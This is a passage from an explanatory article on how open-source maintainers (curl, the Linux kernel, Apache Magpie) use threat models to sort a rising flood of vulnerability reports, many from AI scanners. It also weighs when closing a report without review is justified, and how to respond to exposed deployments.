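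Answers also go out of date. On 26 May, eleven days after Ming Wen's replies, APISIX's management committee removed its dashboard from the scope of the current scan. Developers were separately changing how the dashboard stores the admin key in the browser. The exclusion does not mean the dashboard is safe. A date beside each answer at least shows which decisions came later.

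## Sorting vulnerability reports with the threat model

Maintainers need checked threat models mainly because vulnerability reports now arrive faster than they can review them. Most of these reports describe real bugs, so the hard part is often deciding whether a realistic attacker could gain anything from a given bug.

### Too many accurate reports

The maintainers of curl, the data-transfer program, have documented this pressure in unusual detail. In May 2026, Willison (2026) quoted curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, as saying that security reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate and double the 2025 rate, or more than one a day. In the 11 April issue of his newsletter, *Daniel's week*, Stenberg (2026) counted seven new reports in a week, of which the team confirmed one.

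The volume of reports has changed how the team works. The team accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, except from customers with paid support contracts. Since 26 October, it has asked reporters to file anything below high severity publicly. In *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg invites outsiders to comment on each report while the team decides whether it describes a vulnerability.

The main problem has shifted from invented flaws to real bugs misreported as vulnerabilities. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes a 5 November email in which Anthropic's scanning service reported 45 vulnerabilities. The scanner had found a real problem in 41 cases, but the curl team confirmed only 5 as vulnerabilities (11 percent of the reports) and classed the other 36 (80 percent) as "just a bug". Three of the remaining reports did not describe bugs, and one was completely wrong, because its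 suggested patch would have introduced the flaw it warned about.

Earlier in 2026, the average share of "just a bug" reports was about 43 percent. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the team had recently raised its bar for low-severity vulnerabilities. The team also can't ignore the scanner, because in September an Anthropic researcher used it to find one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time. In rare conditions, that vulnerability could let a malicious server run code on the client.

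Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson (2026) describe similar problems in *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI*, a guide from two open-source foundations. They warn that a dozen people may report the same flaw at about the same time, and that AI tools inflate severity. Many "amazing" findings, they write, need administrator access or a bizarre configuration that users are told never to use. They recommend a documented threat model partly because it gives maintainers something to point to when declining a report.

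### The Linux kernel's rules

The Linux kernel's developers published such a document in May 2026. In *Documentation*, a proposed change to the kernel's manuals, Tarreau (2026) explained that it was needed because automated tools were producing more security reports, and most of them described regular bugs. Linus Torvalds merged the threat model six days later, on 15 May, according to the *History log of /linux/Documentation/process/threat-model.rst* (2026).

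The Linux kernel's *Security bugs* guide reserves the private security list for urgent, easily exploited bugs that give an attacker a capability they shouldn't have "on a correctly configured production system". This is close to the new-capability test, but it accepts fewer deployments than Antiproof does. An exposed Ray server is a realistic deployment but not a correctly configured one, so a reviewer who followed the kernel's wording would exclude it.

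The Linux kernel's threat model also lists classes of problem that its developers don't consider vulnerabilities. Most of them fail one part of an attacker definition:

| Excluded class | Example | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Excess initial privileges | The main administrator crashes the kernel by writing to a privileged device | The attacker already had the capability |
| Configuration | An administrator gives ordinary users write access to a debugging interface | The deployment is one that the developers don't defend |
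| Crafted media | A malicious disk image that only an administrator may mount | The administrator is responsible for the input |
| Physical access | Someone attaches specialised hardware to the machine | The attacker is outside the model |
| Hardening failures | Someone bypasses an extra protection but shows no way to exploit the bypass | The attacker gains nothing demonstrable |

A written threat model still needs interpretation. The kernel's threat model promises local users a "fair share" of the machine's resources, and one reader pointed out that an unfair scheduler would then count as a security bug. Greg KH (2026), a senior kernel developer, replied that the promise held "within reason" and that people should use their best judgement. An LLM agent that applies the sentence literally could produce many reports that maintainers don't want.

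The developers ask anyone who uses an AI assistant to have it read both documents before it reports a bug. They also treat bugs found with AI as already public, because several researchers tend to find the same one, often on the same day. They would rather sort through a borderline report than miss a real vulnerability.

### Magpie's nine steps

Apache Magpie's maintainers also prescribe the order in which a reviewer applies the rules. Under Apache Magpie's threat model, the reviewer works through nine steps and stops at the first match:

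1. The report exactly matches a listed non-finding: `KNOWN-NON-FINDING`.
2. It concerns an unsupported component: `OUT-OF-MODEL`.
3. It depends on an unsupported configuration: `OUT-OF-MODEL`.
4. A dependency failed although Magpie used it as documented: `OUT-OF-MODEL`.
5. The attacker has to control a trusted input: `OUT-OF-MODEL`.
6. The attacker needs a capability that the model excludes: `OUT-OF-MODEL`.
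7. It concerns a protection that the maintainers disclaim: `BY-DESIGN`.
8. It violates a claimed property: `VALID`, or `VALID-HARDENING` for a misuse that is easy to prevent.
9. Nothing above matches: `MODEL-GAP`.

Reviewers may use only these six dispositions, so they can't close a report merely because it seems unlikely to matter. Stenberg's team at curl, by contrast, rejects some reports because they depend on combinations of options that nobody is likely to use. Under Magpie's rules, such a report would probably be a `MODEL-GAP` unless the maintainers had already listed that kind of problem.

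A reviewer checks seven grounds for closing a report before the one ground for accepting it. The order makes sense because an attacker who controls the operator's own settings can break almost any promise, so a reviewer who checked the promises first would accept every report that assumes such control. But it also means that a carelessly worded exclusion overrides a promise, as Magpie's maintainers found in their back-test.

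A `MODEL-GAP` report goes to a person and also triggers a revision of the threat model. For example, Magpie's maintainers promise safe handling of credentials only for certain named tools. If someone reports unsafe credential handling in another tool, the reviewer can't accept the report under that promise or close it just because the promise doesn't cover that tool, so the maintainers have to decide.

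### Why an inference can't close a report

Magpie's maintainers never close a report because of an inferred claim, so the report goes to a person instead. One reason is that inferences can be circular. Suppose an agent sees that a port has no login check and infers that only trusted machines can reach it. Someone then reports the missing login check as a vulnerability. A reviewer who closed the report because of that inference would be using the alleged flaw as evidence that there is no flaw.

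Three invented reports show how the rules work. They concern an inference server that serves paying customers, and its threat model follows Magpie's format:

| Report | First match | Claim behind the match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer can download another customer's results | Step 8 | "Customers can't read each other's results" (documented) | `VALID` |
| A doctored cache file runs code when the server starts | Step 5 | "Only the operator can write to the cache" (documented) | `OUT-OF-MODEL`, closed |
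| Anyone who connects to the worker port can run code | Step 6 | "Attackers can't connect to the worker network" (inferred) | Escalated |

The verdict on the cache file depends on where the attacker starts. If the report showed that a customer's upload could overwrite the cache, step 5 would no longer match, and the reviewer would have to continue.

The reviewer sends the report about the worker port to the maintainers and asks whether operators must isolate the worker network. If they confirm this, the claim's tag changes to "maintainer", and the reviewer can close this report and later ones like it. If they say that customers may be able to reach the port, the exclusion has to be removed. If the threat model had contained no claim about the port, the report would have been classified as a `MODEL-GAP`, and the maintainers would have had to write the missing claim.

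This protection takes maintainers' time. If a draft is made up mostly of inferences, they will have to answer many questions, which they hoped to avoid. They can reduce the load by first confirming the few inferences that would decide the most reports.

### Discarding findings or ranking them lower

Researchers who scan other people's projects face a similar decision before they report anything. They can discard out-of-scope findings or rank them lower, and Shakevsky and colleagues built both options into Antiproof. An invented example shows how much this choice matters. An agent judges 600 of 1,000 findings out of scope, but 12 of those 600 are real vulnerabilities that belong in scope. The team can review 500 findings.

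If the team discards the 600 and reviews only the other 400, it misses all 12 vulnerabilities and has money left for 100 more reviews. If it ranks the 600 lower instead, it can use that money to review 100 of them, which would include two of the 12 on average if picked at random. The team would do better if the agent put its least certain verdicts first, such as those that rest on an inference about who can reach a port.

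With money for only 400 reviews, the team would miss all 12 under either policy. Ranking would still keep the findings in the queue, so if a maintainer later corrects the threat model, the team can move the affected ones up without repeating the scan. A team that discards findings can get much of the same benefit by logging each one with the claim that ruled it out.

Ranking also fits Magpie's closure rule better. An agent's inferred threat model may contain few claims that a maintainer has confirmed, so a team can use it to decide which findings to review first, but it seldom justifies dropping one.

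### When closing without review makes sense

Let *p* be the chance that a verdict is wrong, meaning that the report a reviewer is about to close describes a real vulnerability. Let *L* be the cost of missing that vulnerability and *R* the cost of a careful review. It makes sense to close the report without review only if:

**p × L < R**

With an illustrative review cost of $200 and an illustrative loss of $100,000, the threshold is 200/100,000, or 0.2 percent. The team should skip the review only if fewer than one in 500 such closures would be a mistake. The threshold depends heavily on the loss:

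| Illustrative loss from a missed vulnerability | Highest acceptable chance of error with a $200 review |
|---|---|
| $2,000 | 10% |
| $20,000 | 1% |
| $100,000 | 0.2% |
| $1,000,000 | 0.02% |

A team can therefore close a report of a trivial flaw on fairly weak grounds, but it needs very good grounds to close a report of a flaw that might let an attacker take over a server.

The chance *p* of wrongly dismissing a real vulnerability is smaller than the error rate of the scope verdict, because many in-scope reports are harmless. If an agent's out-of-scope verdicts are wrong 2 percent of the time, and one in ten of the wrongly excluded reports describes a real vulnerability, then *p* is 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.2 percent, which equals the threshold for a $100,000 loss.

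The formula also assumes that a review always catches the mistake. If reviewers catch only 80 percent of mistakes, a review is worth less and the threshold rises to 0.25 percent.

Showing that an agent meets such a standard is hard. By the sampling formula for clean checks, a team would need about 1,500 closed reports with no mistakes to be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 0.2 percent. Xiong and Zhang's best agent did very well on C and C++ alarms, but even there 4.5 percent of its dismissals were wrong. Most projects have too few old reports for this test, so they need some other reason to trust each kind of closure, such as an explicit statement from the maintainers that covers the case.

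Automated tests cost so little that skipping one makes sense only when the chance of error is very small. Antiproof's scan cost about 16 cents per candidate. At that price, and with a $100,000 loss, the chance of error would have to be below two in a million. The average would understate the cost of a full test if many candidates had dropped out early, but even at $16 per test the threshold would be only 0.016 percent. It is therefore better, where possible, to test findings automatically and then use the threat model to decide which results people should read first.

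The $200 figure may also be too low for an overloaded team. Reviewing one report delays the others, so the cost of review includes the harm from a serious flaw that waits in the queue. This supports closing more reports, but it more strongly supports reviewing them in order of *p* × *L*.

Accepting too many reports also creates work outside the project, which the formula leaves out. Stenberg estimates that libcurl, the library behind curl, has about thirty billion installations. Each CVE that the project publishes makes security teams around the world check and update their software. Volunteers spend their time on reviews, while users are harmed by missed vulnerabilities, so a maintainer who considers only the project's own workload will close too many reports. A reporter who spends no time on the review has the opposite incentive and will send too many.

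### Out of scope but exposed

Sometimes the maintainers have good grounds for calling a finding out of scope, but many operators run the software in a way that leaves them exposed. Magpie has no separate disposition for this case. If the maintainers have listed the configuration as unsupported, the reviewer stops at step 3 and closes the report, however many operators use it.

After maintainers decide that a report doesn't describe a vulnerability, they can still fix the behaviour, change a default, warn operators, record the dispute, or do several of these.

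A fix is the best response if it takes little work and breaks nothing that legitimate users need. The kernel's developers fix many bugs that they don't consider vulnerabilities, and the team that assigns CVE numbers may give one of these bugs a number later. To protect the few people who may be exposed, they publish the fix without explaining how to exploit the bug, and they share any working attack only with the maintainers.

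curl's maintainers also keep the fix separate from the verdict. In December 2025 they fixed a bug in how curl matched a website's name against its certificate, but decided that the conditions for an attack were too unlikely to justify a CVE number. The reporter appealed to MITRE, which agreed with them on 24 June 2026. By then users had had a corrected version of the code available for months, so the argument over the label had not delayed their protection.

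Sometimes the fix belongs in another program. If a desktop automatically mounts a malicious disk image, the kernel's developers hold the automounter responsible, because it should have checked the image first. This is reasonable only if somebody tells the automounter's developers, so a reviewer who closes a report for this reason should forward it to the other program's developers.

If operators are exposed because they kept the default settings, changing the default protects far more of them than a warning would. The new default can break existing installations, so maintainers may need to introduce it in stages, as Ray's maintainers did with token authentication. It also does little for operators who never upgrade or who turn the protection off.

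A warning suits behaviour that some users need and others should avoid. It can also reduce reports, since Stenberg traced several in the spring of 2026 to unclear documentation. But clear documentation only helps if reporters consult it. When Anthropic's Mythos model scanned curl in May, three of its five "confirmed" vulnerabilities were limitations that curl's manuals already described. A warning also doesn't protect operators who never read it, as the exposed Ray servers show.

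Recording the dispute is worthwhile however the maintainers respond. The record should separate the project's verdict from the evidence about deployments. For Ray's missing authentication, it would include the maintainers' requirement of a controlled network and the attacks on exposed servers. Operators can then check whether their own installation is on a controlled network or exposed, and a scanning tool can warn them without claiming that the maintainers consider the missing authentication a vulnerability.

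Writing down the reason for a decision also saves work if someone questions it again. MITRE asked curl's maintainers to explain their decision in February, May and June, and each time Stenberg could send a similar answer with a link to the same public discussion.
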